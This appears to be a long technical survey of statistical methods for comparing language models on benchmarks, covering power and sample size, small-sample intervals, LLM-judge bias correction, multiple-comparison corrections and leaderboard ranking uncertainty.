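Researchers have started to report variation between tasks separately from variation in the responses and grading within each task. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 language-teaching tasks, follows Miller in doing this.

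The split also affects how many questions a benchmark needs. Miller calculates that 969 questions are enough to detect a true difference of 3 points with 80% power, and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The calculation assumes the evenly spread chances above, a correlation of 0.5 between the models and no answer noise. A correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance of the difference by half, not by a third as Miller writes, so the corrected number is 727. With answer noise included, the same formula requires about 1,000 questions if a researcher averages ten sampled answers per question, which matches Miller's advice. With a single answer per question it requires about 3,600, so 1,000 would be much too few.

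### Why a lower temperature can backfire

At temperature zero, a model normally gives its most likely answer every time, which reduces answer noise. However, Miller advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose unless the researcher wants to study the model at the lower temperature.

If a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, lowering the temperature from 1 to zero doesn't reduce the total variance. The model now always gets right a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always gets wrong one it used to get right 40% of the time. This removes the answer noise but triples Var(x) from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is then 1/4, the same as for one sampled answer per question at temperature 1, and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce it.

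Setting the temperature to zero can also change the score. If the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, its average score is 67%. At temperature zero the score rises to 75%, because the model's most likely answer is right on three quarters of the questions.

Wang found the same trade-off in real data from CRUXEval, a benchmark about predicting what short programs do. Question noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and answer noise at 0.8, while the total noise stayed about the same.

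### Noise across many pairs of models

Wang measured paired noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found the total predictable. For two models of similar accuracy p on n questions, the standard error of the difference is usually close to √(p(1 − p)/n), which is also the standard error of one model's score. An unpaired calculation would give a standard error about 41% larger.

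Readers can use this rule to check published results quickly. If two models score around 80% on 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, so a gap smaller than about 3.5 points is probably not significant. The rule does not account for clustering, and Wang notes some exceptions, such as multiple-choice tests on which the models score close to chance.

The rule implies that pairing typically halves the variance, so a paired comparison needs about half as many questions. Kotawala's results are similar. In 40 comparisons of small open-weight models, an unpaired design would have needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, whose sample-size formula is in fact paired.)

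Wang's measurements also show that answer noise usually exceeds question noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from question sampling was typically less than half as large as the standard error from answer sampling. For two training runs that started from the same model, it was about a sixth as large. Averaging over several answers to each question can therefore make a test much more sensitive, as Wang's HumanEval figures show for a model with 50% accuracy.

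| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 2–4 points |

With enough answers per question, Dreadnought's 3.1-point lead on HumanEval might have been significant after all.

However, average accuracy isn't always the measure that matters. In an example from Wang, model A has a 10% chance of being right on every question, while model B is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the rest. B's average is 50% and A's is 10%. But if a program can check the answers, as it can for formal proofs, repeated attempts will eventually give A a correct answer to every question, while B will never solve more than half. A significance test on the averages would favour B, the worse model for that use.

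### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which covers all potential questions like them.

The best estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy are about the same, but their uncertainties differ. Benchmark accuracy concerns a fixed set of questions, so only answer noise matters. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, also includes question noise, so its intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy. The formula is valid for generalized accuracy, and collecting more answers per question narrows the interval.

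Keller and colleagues also propose generalized linear mixed models, which other fields have used for a long time. A simple model of this type is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the language model − difficulty of the question

Here p is the probability of a correct answer. A language model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 2. The statistical model treats the difficulties as random draws from a distribution and estimates that distribution from the data. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that Miller's paired test is a special case of a related mixed model and that, under an extra assumption, his clustered formula is also a special case.

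Keller and colleagues tested their approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). In NIST's comparison on GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model and simple averaging gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the mixed model's intervals were narrower. This extra precision depends on extra assumptions, so the intervals could be misleadingly narrow if, for example, the questions' real difficulties do not follow the assumed distribution. Mixed models offer some ways to check this.

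They are also useful for examining the benchmark itself. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the language models. On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% on both reading simple tables and judging whether arguments are valid. Their results varied more between attempts at the same question on the argument task, and more between questions on the table task. Repeating questions should therefore improve the precision of the score more on the argument task, while adding new questions should improve it more on the table task.

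### Are the questions ever a random sample?

Generalized accuracy makes sense only if the benchmark represents a population of questions. Bean and colleagues found that only 7.0% of 445 benchmarks chose their questions purely at random from a defined set of tasks, and another 10.1% used random sampling for part of the selection. About 39% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, taking whatever data are easy to get. For example, a benchmark may reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. AIME's writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the results poorly predict performance on problems with large numbers.

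Other benchmarks use questions selected for their difficulty. HellaSwag's wrong answers, for example, were filtered to keep ones that fooled existing models. Kotawala's two p-values for HellaSwag, 0.049 and 0.054, do not account for that selection.

As with corpora, no formula can correct for a biased selection. *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* (2012) calls inference from convenience samples "a risky business" and argues that statistical technique helps little without a deep understanding of how the data arose.

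In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) varied the weights of benchmark questions to measure how much the mixture matters. Across 100,000 random weightings, a model's accuracy could vary by up to 10 points on three of their four benchmarks. On ANLI, a test of logical inference, the top two models changed places in about half of the weightings.

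These numbers mostly reflect ordinary sampling noise, because drawing weights in this way is equivalent to a form of the bootstrap. With 1,200 questions, the standard error is about 1.4 points, and the lowest and highest of 100,000 bootstrap scores would normally be about 12 points apart. Weightings based on groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together are better evidence. They moved some models by up to five places, although some of these weightings kept only one question from each group, which also adds noise.

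The most useful weighting matches a particular use. In an illustration by Ailem and colleagues, seven of a benchmark's 12 questions are about mathematics. A model that is good at mathematics may then rank first, even though another would be better for a company that mostly needs text.

Sometimes the population is real. A researcher who randomly picks 1,000 of the 5,000 MATH questions to save money can draw valid conclusions about all 5,000. The usual confidence interval is about 12% too wide, because the sample already contains a fifth of the population.

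Usually, though, the population of questions is imaginary. Kotawala writes that without a real population, the gap between two models on a benchmark is a fixed quantity and no test is needed. This is true only if the models' answers are also fixed. If the models sample their answers, another run could give a different gap, so an interval for benchmark accuracy is still useful.

A researcher can also interpret the usual interval more modestly, as a range for questions that the same people might have written or collected in the same way. This is still informative, because a lead that could easily disappear with another batch of such questions is weak evidence for any broader claim. Even a lead that would survive another batch may not extend to other kinds of question. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, imagines a coding benchmark with very stable scores whose questions come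 from a popular tutorial site. If the leading models also trained on that site, a larger sample of its questions would narrow the interval without showing which model is the better programmer.

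## Small test sets and human ratings

In Miller's example, Dreadnought's lead of 3.1 points on HumanEval was not significant. A true lead of 6.2 points would fit the data as well as no difference would, so the result does not show that the two models are equally good. A non-significant result is informative only if the test was likely to detect a difference large enough to matter.

Sample size matters most when the claim is a tie. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019) re-examines claims that machine translation had reached human quality, and warns that a tie between human and machine may be a Type II error caused by a small sample. To show that two models are about equal, a researcher needs a narrow confidence interval around zero for the difference in their scores. If the models disagree on 20% of questions, a 95% interval of ±1 point requires about 7,700 questions.

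### How many items a comparison needs

For right-or-wrong answers, the sample size depends on the true gap in accuracy, δ, and on the share of items that exactly one model gets right, d:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

The term d − δ² is the variance of the difference on one item. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96, the number of standard errors at which a gap becomes significant. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84, the extra margin that puts 80% of samples beyond that point. If two models disagree on 20% of items and truly differ by 2 points:

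n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 − 0.0004) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,900

| Models disagree on | True gap of 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of items | 7,800 | 2,000 | 310 |
| 20% of items | 15,700 | 3,900 | 620 |
| 30% of items | 23,500 | 5,900 | 930 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of items needed to detect it. With a fixed test set, the smallest true gap detectable with 80% power is about 2.8 standard errors, which is about 6 points for Galleon and Dreadnought on HumanEval.

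Researchers have to estimate d and δ before running the test. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) suggest estimating them from results on validation data. They checked this on the leaderboard of SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering benchmark, by comparing each new system with the previous best. Validation results predicted at least 80% power for 19 systems. Of these, 14 (74%) were significantly better than the previous best on the test data, compared with only 3 of the other 124.

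Calculating statistical power after a test from the observed gap adds no information, because the result only restates the p-value. At a significance threshold of 0.05, a p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives an "observed power" of about 50%.

### Power in published comparisons

Card and colleagues estimated the smallest detectable improvement over the best system of May 2020 on several tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. They compared this minimum with the average improvement in papers that claimed a new record.

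| Task | Test items | Best accuracy | Detectable gain | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 147 | 94.5% | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1,725 | 92.0% | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 (opinions in film reviews) | 1,821 | 97.2% | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE (logical inference) | 3,000 | 91.7% | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI (whether a passage answers a question) | 5,463 | 97.5% | 0.55 | 1.31 |
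| QQP (duplicate questions) | 390,965 | 91.0% | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest test sets, the typical claimed gain was much smaller than the smallest detectable gain. On WNLI, a system would have had to be nearly perfect for its improvement to be detectable. The average gains come from comparisons with older, weaker systems, so later gains were probably even smaller.

Most of the papers did not run a significance test on the test set. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of 57 claimed improvements had at least 80% power, and that about 51% would have been significant if tested. These estimates are rough because they use a regression to predict how often the systems disagreed.

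"With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility" estimates that a machine translation test set of 2,000 sentences gives about 75% power to detect a difference of 1 BLEU point. The standard error behind that estimate implies about 26% power for half a point, which is consistent with Koehn's finding of 30% on 3,000 sentences. The estimate comes from four pairs of English–German systems, and pairs with more similar outputs would need fewer sentences.

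### Why small studies exaggerate

Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. Suppose a new model is truly 2 points better than an old one, the two disagree on 10% of items, and the test set has 500 items. Card and colleagues put the power at about 25%. The observed gap has to be about 2.8 points to reach significance, so every significant result in the new model's favour overstates the true gap. On average, significant gaps are 1.9 times the size of the true gap. With 2,000 items, power is nearly 80% and the ratio falls to 1.1.

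If the true gap were only half a point, significant results on 500 items would overstate it at least fivefold, and about one in six of them would favour the wrong model. Journals and conferences that prefer significant results would then publish many exaggerated gains.

If small studies are published only when their results are impressive, they should report larger effects than big studies do. Card and colleagues checked this in 117 comparisons based on human ratings, from 41 papers at a 2019 conference. The correlation between study size and effect size was in the expected direction but tiny (−0.07, p = 0.32). This is weak evidence either way, because 69% of the comparisons used 100 items or fewer, which leaves few large studies to compare them with.

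### Human ratings

Scores in a rating study vary with the items and the raters as well as the systems. Some texts are harder to write well than others, and raters differ in how generous they are and what they care about. Card and colleagues estimated both kinds of variation from existing data sets and simulated new studies. The most common design, 100 items with three raters each, usually had less than 80% power unless the true difference was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a full step on a six-point scale. Even when raters and items varied little, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items required ten or more ratings per item.

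Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, argue that human evaluations are even more underpowered than this, because researchers look for subtle differences in very noisy data and usually analyse ratings as if every step on the scale were equal. The step from "very disfluent" to "disfluent" may not be the same size as the one from "slightly disfluent" to "slightly fluent".

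Howcroft and Rieser recommend an ordinal model, which assumes that a rater has a continuous impression of quality and picks the category whose thresholds that impression falls between. The model estimates the thresholds from the data, so the categories don't have to be evenly spaced. In simulations, an ordinal model with 50 items had about as much power as the usual linear model with 100.

In the real data sets, 9 of 12 estimated differences between systems were smaller than three quarters of a step. A study with 100 items and three ratings each would need the ordinal model to detect a difference of three quarters of a step with 80% power, unless the ratings varied unusually little.

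The simulations favour the ordinal model somewhat, because Howcroft and Rieser used such a model to generate the ratings. They also ran only 100 simulated studies per setting, so each power estimate has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. But the ordinal model did better in every setting, and a researcher can adopt it without collecting more ratings. Clearer instructions also help, as raters in one data set agreed more when they got more detailed guidance.

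### Intervals for very small benchmarks

The sample-size formula and Miller's intervals rely on the normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using this approximation for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. Such benchmarks are increasingly common because expert questions are expensive. MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, has 75 tasks, and a single AIME mathematics exam has 15 questions.

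The extreme case is a model that gets 10 out of 10 right. The usual standard error is √(1 × 0/10) = 0, so the 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if the model could never make a mistake. The Wilson interval avoids this. For a score p̂ on n items, with z = 1.96, it is:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For a score of 10 out of 10, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.72 to 1. The interval contains every true accuracy that a test would not reject, when the test calculates the standard error from that accuracy instead of from the observed score. It includes 0.80, for example, because a model with that accuracy would get all ten right about 11% of the time.

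Bowyer and colleagues simulated 20,000 benchmarks at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 items, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. The usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time at 100 items, and less often on smaller benchmarks. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely, but the Wilson interval came close to its target rate at every size.

They also recommend a Bayesian method. It starts with a prior, here one that treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and updates it with the results. After 10 correct answers out of 10, the 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.998. The method extends to clustered questions and paired comparisons, where the usual intervals also missed the true value too often on small samples.

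A Bayesian analysis can also give the probability that one model is better. If one model scores 10 out of 10 and another scores 8, the probability that the first is better is 89% when the analysis treats their results as independent. This sounds much stronger than the p-value of 0.47 that Fisher's exact test gives for the same data. The 89% depends on a prior that treats accuracies of 5% and 85% as equally likely.

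The simulations favor the Bayesian intervals because they drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that the intervals assume, which guarantees correct coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the usual ones. They recommend alternatives to the normal approximation even if it is good enough when its assumptions hold, because it is hard to tell in advance how many items are enough and the alternatives are just as easy to use.

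*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, September 2026) is a partial reply that introduces a software package called evalstats. Based on simulations, Arawjo supports the Wilson interval for single scores and warns even more strongly against using the bootstrap with fewer than 100 items. For paired right-or-wrong answers, though, an older method by Douglas Bonett and Robert Price had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method, which got worse beyond about 125 items.

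The Bonett–Price method adds one imaginary win for each model before calculating the interval. If two models get exactly the same questions right on a 20-question test, the usual interval for the gap in their accuracy has zero width. The Bonett–Price interval extends about 13 percentage points on each side of zero, which reflects the uncertainty of such a small test much better.

### When a model does the rating

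Human ratings are expensive, so many researchers have a language model judge the outputs instead. These judges can be systematically biased, for example toward longer answers. A significance test on judge scores cannot correct this bias, just as it cannot correct bias in a translation metric.

When a judge favors one system, collecting more data makes a false positive more likely. Suppose two systems are equally good, but the judge rates one of them 0.1 points higher on average, and scores have a standard deviation of 1. With 100 independent answers from each system, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive about 11% of the time. This rises to 61% with 1,000 answers from each, and to practically 100% with 10,000.

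Researchers often justify using a judge by showing that it agrees with human raters on a small sample, but Arawjo found that this gives little protection against false positives. In simulations with five-point ratings, the false positive rate was highest when agreement was around 0.80 to 0.90 on common measures, which researchers call "almost perfect". The likely reason is that noise in a judge's ratings masks its bias as well as any real differences, so a small bias is easier to detect when the judge is consistent.

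Arawjo also gives a real example, using 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters' scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). The average scores from six model judges did (p = 0.0002), even though the judges' agreement with the human raters was 0.66, which is conventionally called "substantial".

The remedy in evalstats is prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human ratings to estimate the judge's error. In its simplest form:

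corrected difference = judge's difference on the unrated items + average of (human difference − judge's difference) on the human-rated items

If the judge's scores put system A ahead by 0.30 but overstate its lead by 0.20 on the items that people also rated, the corrected lead is 0.10. Its standard error includes the uncertainty in the 0.20 correction. The human-rated items must be a random sample not used to tune the judge. In the essay example, with 30 human-rated essays per topic, the corrected p-value was 0.31. Over 300 random selections of those essays, the corrected test rejected the null hypothesis 5.0% of the time.

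Gao, Sicilia and Shi reported similar results for machine translation in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (August 2026). Nominal 95% intervals based only on a language model's scores contained the true difference in human ratings about 30% of the time. Corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from the human ratings alone. But when there were few human ratings, a corrected test based on the normal distribution could reject the null hypothesis too often, and they offer a permutation version for that case.

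The judge's contribution is modest unless it tracks human ratings closely. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and human ones, n human ratings among N judged items are worth about:

n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

With 30 human ratings, 300 judged items and ρ² = 0.4, the effective sample size is 47 human ratings. An unlimited number of judge scores would raise it only to 50.

### Certifying a failure rate

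*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, January 2026) uses human labels to correct a test's threshold instead of the scores. The test's null hypothesis is that a model's failure rate is at or above a limit α, so rejecting the null hypothesis certifies the model as safe enough.

1. On a small human-labelled set, estimate the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of real failures it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of good answers it flags.
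2. Convert the limit into the rate at which the judge would flag a model exactly at that limit: α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.
3. Lower this threshold to allow for sampling error in the judge's results and in both estimated rates.
4. Certify the model if the judge flags a smaller share of a large set of answers.

Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 25%, and the judge flags 90% of failures and 10% of good answers. A model exactly at the limit would be flagged 30% of the time. With 100 human labels, 25 of them failures, and 10,000 judge labels, the final threshold for the flag rate is about 25%, which is 5 points lower. Nearly all of that margin comes from uncertainty about the judge's error rates, so collecting more judge labels would hardly help. In this example, the 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels together are about as informative as 130 human labels alone.

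A worse judge can make the test less powerful than a test on the human labels alone. In this example, a judge that flagged 70% of failures and 20% of good answers would do so. Feng and colleagues also found that prediction-powered inference usually had more power than their method. They prefer theirs because it shows how the judge errs, which helps in choosing a better judge.

Feng and colleagues describe the control of false certifications as guaranteed, but their theorem includes an error term that disappears only as the samples grow. Their method also shares a weakness with the usual interval for 10 out of 10. If the judge happens to flag all ten failures in a small human-labelled set, the formula treats the judge's true positive rate as 100%, with no uncertainty. They suggest exact binomial bounds as a future improvement for such cases.

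## Many models and many data sets at once

A leaderboard of six models involves 15 comparisons, one for each pair. In general, K models form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 models form 190. If all 20 were equally good, testing every pair at the 0.05 level would produce 9.5 false positives on average.

### Two error rates and three corrections

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. The false discovery rate, a more lenient criterion, is the average share of false positives among the significant results, counted as zero when nothing is significant.

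Suppose a researcher compares four models and gets the six p-values below, five of which are under 0.05. Three common corrections replace 0.05 with stricter thresholds.

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.026 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
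| 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 0.400 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

- Bonferroni divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result, 0.05/6, for every p-value. One comparison is significant.
- Holm starts with the smallest p-value and compares it with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Two comparisons are significant.
- Benjamini–Hochberg compares the i-th smallest p-value with i × 0.05/6, finds the last one that passes, and accepts it and everything above it in the table. Four comparisons are significant, including the one at 0.026, which misses its own threshold.

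Bonferroni and Holm both keep the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, no matter how the tests depend on each other. Holm always finds at least as many differences, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity. Benjamini–Hochberg controls only the false discovery rate, and its guarantee requires the tests to be independent or to have a particular kind of positive dependence. Comparisons that share a model don't always meet this requirement.

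### Six models on MMLU-Pro

Juan Francisco Mandujano Reyes (August 2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Six uncorrected tests gave at least one false positive in 19.2% of 2,000 runs. Bonferroni's correction reduced this to 4.2%.

Six independent tests would have had a 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, chance of at least one false positive. The real rate is lower because the tests overlap, so a model that scores well by chance looks good in all three of its comparisons. This overlap comes from the comparisons sharing a model and would be just as large if the models' scores were uncorrelated, although Mandujano Reyes attributes it to their correlation of 0.5. In theory, the rate is about 20% for four equally good models and 37% for six.

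Mandujano Reyes then compared six real models with about 7 billion parameters each on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Paired tests showed significant differences in five of the 15 pairs, and three remained significant after correction.

| Better model | Weaker model | Gap in points | p-value | After Bonferroni or Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 5.3 | <0.001 | Significant |
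| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 4.0 | 0.001 | Significant |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Yi-6B | 3.8 | 0.003 | Significant |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 3.7 | 0.009 | Not significant |
| Yi-6B-Chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 3.3 | 0.010 | Not significant |

Mandujano Reyes concludes that the last two differences are indistinguishable from noise. That is too strong, because Benjamini–Hochberg would keep all five differences (its threshold for the fifth p-value is 0.0167). Whether the last two count as significant depends on which error rate the researcher wants to control. None of the five neighbouring pairs in the ranking differed significantly even before correction, so no correction can establish their order.

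### The omnibus test

An omnibus test checks a single null hypothesis, that all the models are equally good. Mandujano Reyes used a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which computes:

F = variation between the models' averages / variation left over after removing model and question effects

For the six models, F was 4.45, with a p-value of 0.0005. Ignoring which question each answer belonged to lowered F to 2.90 and raised the p-value to 0.013, because differences in question difficulty then stayed in the denominator of F.

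This analysis assumes roughly normal errors, which right-or-wrong answers don't have. The Friedman test avoids this assumption by ranking the models within each question. If two of the six models get a question right, they share ranks 1 and 2 and get 1.5 each, and the other four share ranks 3 to 6 and get 4.5 each. If all six are equally good, their average ranks over the benchmark should be about the same. The Friedman test also gave a p-value of 0.0005.

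Mandujano Reyes recommends running an omnibus test before making any claim about a pair of models. The test is a useful summary, but Holm's procedure controls the family-wise error rate without it. An omnibus test also cannot replace Holm's correction. If one model is much worse than five equal ones, the omnibus test will reject the null hypothesis, and uncorrected pairwise tests among those five will still produce a false positive more than a quarter of the time.

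### A pair on the borderline

Whether Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B differ significantly after a Bonferroni correction depends on the procedure. The paired test gave a p-value of 0.003, just under the corrected threshold of 0.0033. Mandujano Reyes also fitted a mixed model, which pools the leftover variation from all six models and so gives every pair nearly the same standard error. With that model, the p-value was 0.0034, just above the threshold.

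The difference between this pair would still have been significant under Holm, whose threshold for the third-smallest p-value is 0.05/13, or 0.0038. It was also significant under Tukey's test, with an adjusted p-value of 0.040. Tukey's test is based on how large the biggest gap among six equal models would typically be. This accounts for the overlap between comparisons and makes the test less strict than Bonferroni. Its guarantee is exact only for balanced data with independent errors, and approximate for a mixed model. The evidence about this pair therefore hardly changed, and the difference lost significance only under Bonferroni.

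### From pairs to ranks

Corrected tests can also give each model a range of possible ranks. As *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains, if three models are significantly better than a given model, its rank can be no better than fourth, and the number of significantly worse models limits how low it can be. If the correction covers all pairs, all the ranges are correct at once at least 95% of the time. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) computes such ranges from Holm-corrected paired tests. With this method, the three differences that remained significant on MMLU-Pro give these ranges.

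| Model | Accuracy | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 29.1% | 1–4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 27.8% | 1–5 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 27.1% | 1–6 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 25.5% | 1–6 |
| Yi-6B | 25.3% | 2–6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 23.8% | 3–6 |

1,497 questions were enough to show that the models differ but told almost nothing about their order.

Ranges that hold for all models at once are wider than ranges for one model at a time. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) points out that the wider ranges keep their guarantee even if a reader looks at the ranking first and then picks out the interesting models, which is how most people read a leaderboard. It also tries a margin of two percentage points, ignoring smaller differences in accuracy, so that a huge benchmark can't separate models over differences too small to matter.

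### Nine models on MMLU

Larger benchmarks separate models better. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper on a software package for these tests, re-analysed results on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, for nine models from Meta's Llama 3 report. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight score gaps between models ranked next to each other were not significant.

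| Higher-ranked model | Next model | Gap in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.065 |
| Llama 3 70B | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 | 0.065 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | 1.3 | 0.065 |

The three adjusted values are identical because Holm's procedure never assigns a smaller adjusted value to a larger p-value. The uncorrected p-values are about 0.02 to 0.03, so the correction alone made the results non-significant.

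The result probably makes the ranking look less reliable than it is. Meta published only each model's accuracy, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test. If pairing halves the variance, as it typically does, all eight gaps become clearly significant. Chandrahas therefore calls three an upper bound on the number of gaps that are not significant. That holds only if the questions are independent, because clustering by subject could increase the variance and leave more gaps short of significance.

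As with word frequencies, a permutation test needs enough shuffles to reach the corrected threshold. With 33 models, which form 528 pairs, 9,999 shuffles are too few for any difference, however large, to be significant after a Bonferroni or Holm correction.

### On how many data sets does an improvement hold?

NLP papers often test a new system on several data sets and count those where it does significantly better. In the 2017 survey, hardly any of these papers corrected for running multiple tests. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) replaces the count with an estimate that exceeds the true number of improvements at most 5% of the time.

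The method tests, for each number u, the null hypothesis that the new system is better on fewer than u of the N data sets. With the p-values sorted from smallest to largest, there are two ways to combine them:

p (Bonferroni) = (N − u + 1) × the u-th smallest p-value

p (Fisher) = Pr(χ² ≥ −2 × the sum of ln p over the u-th smallest p-value and all larger ones)

The chi-square distribution in Fisher's version has 2(N − u + 1) degrees of freedom. The estimate is the largest u for which the test rejects this hypothesis and the hypotheses for all smaller values of u. When u equals N, both formulas reduce to the largest p-value, so if every test is significant, a claim of improvement on every data set needs no correction.

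Dror and colleagues applied this to two parsers, Mate and Redshift, on seven genres of English text. Mate scored higher on all seven, with these p-values:

0.0046, 0.0376, 0.0823, 0.0912, 0.0969, 0.0979, 0.1662

A simple count gives two significant wins, while Fisher's method gives five. For u = 5, Fisher's method combines the three largest p-values into a single p-value of 0.045. Each of the three is weak evidence alone, but three independent tests would rarely all give p-values this low if Mate were no better on any of those genres. Fisher's method doesn't identify which five genres they are, so Dror and colleagues also use Holm's procedure, which identifies only news magazines.

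The correction can also lower the number of significant wins. In another comparison, two systems learned to tell positive from negative reviews of one kind of product and then classified reviews of another kind. The newer system had significant wins in 10 of 12 set-ups. But each set-up shares its test reviews with two others, and Fisher's method requires independent data sets. In a simulation of 100 data sets, about two thirds of them correlated and none with a real improvement, Fisher's method overestimated the number of improvements 23% of the time. The Bonferroni version allows for any dependence between data sets and reduces the 10 wins to 6.

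### New languages and new tasks

Replicability analysis supports conclusions only about the data sets tested, so a developer who wants to know how a model will do in other languages has to treat the tested languages as a sample.

Sälevä and colleagues did this for six systems that find names in text, using 61 data sets in 51 languages. The standard deviation of scores was 6 to 14 points between data sets, but mostly 1 to 2 points between training runs or resampled test sets. Of the 15 pairwise differences between systems, 13 were larger than two standard errors when they kept the 61 data sets fixed, but only 8 were when they drew 10 data sets at random each time.

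Part of that drop occurs because an average over 10 data sets is noisier than one over 61. Scaling the standard errors back to 61 data sets suggests that about 11 differences would pass, so treating the languages as a sample removes a few findings, but well under half of them.

The choice of average sometimes affects a ranking of models more than noise does, and no significance test can determine which average is right. In one comparison, four language models answered questions in 12 languages. The top and bottom places never changed across 1,000 simulations, but the order of the middle two models depended on the average. The ordinary mean put them in one order in 75.5% of simulations, while the geometric mean, which penalises very low scores more heavily, put them in the opposite order in 94.9%.

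### Leaderboards built from votes

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by public vote. A user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user picks the better answer or declares a tie. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe how the site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model:

Pr(model i beats model j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Here θ is a model's score. A model that scores 0.2 higher than another beats it about 55% of the time. The software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, then rescales them for display.

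Intervals for the scores can come from the bootstrap, which resamples the votes and refits the model each time, or from the "sandwich" formula, which calculates the standard errors directly. In large samples, the sandwich formula remains valid even if preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry equation, for example if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Chiang and colleagues chose it because its intervals were narrower in large samples. The site's older public code used the bootstrap. The package that LMArena released in December 2025 uses a direct formula instead, which helped make the software more than 30 times faster.

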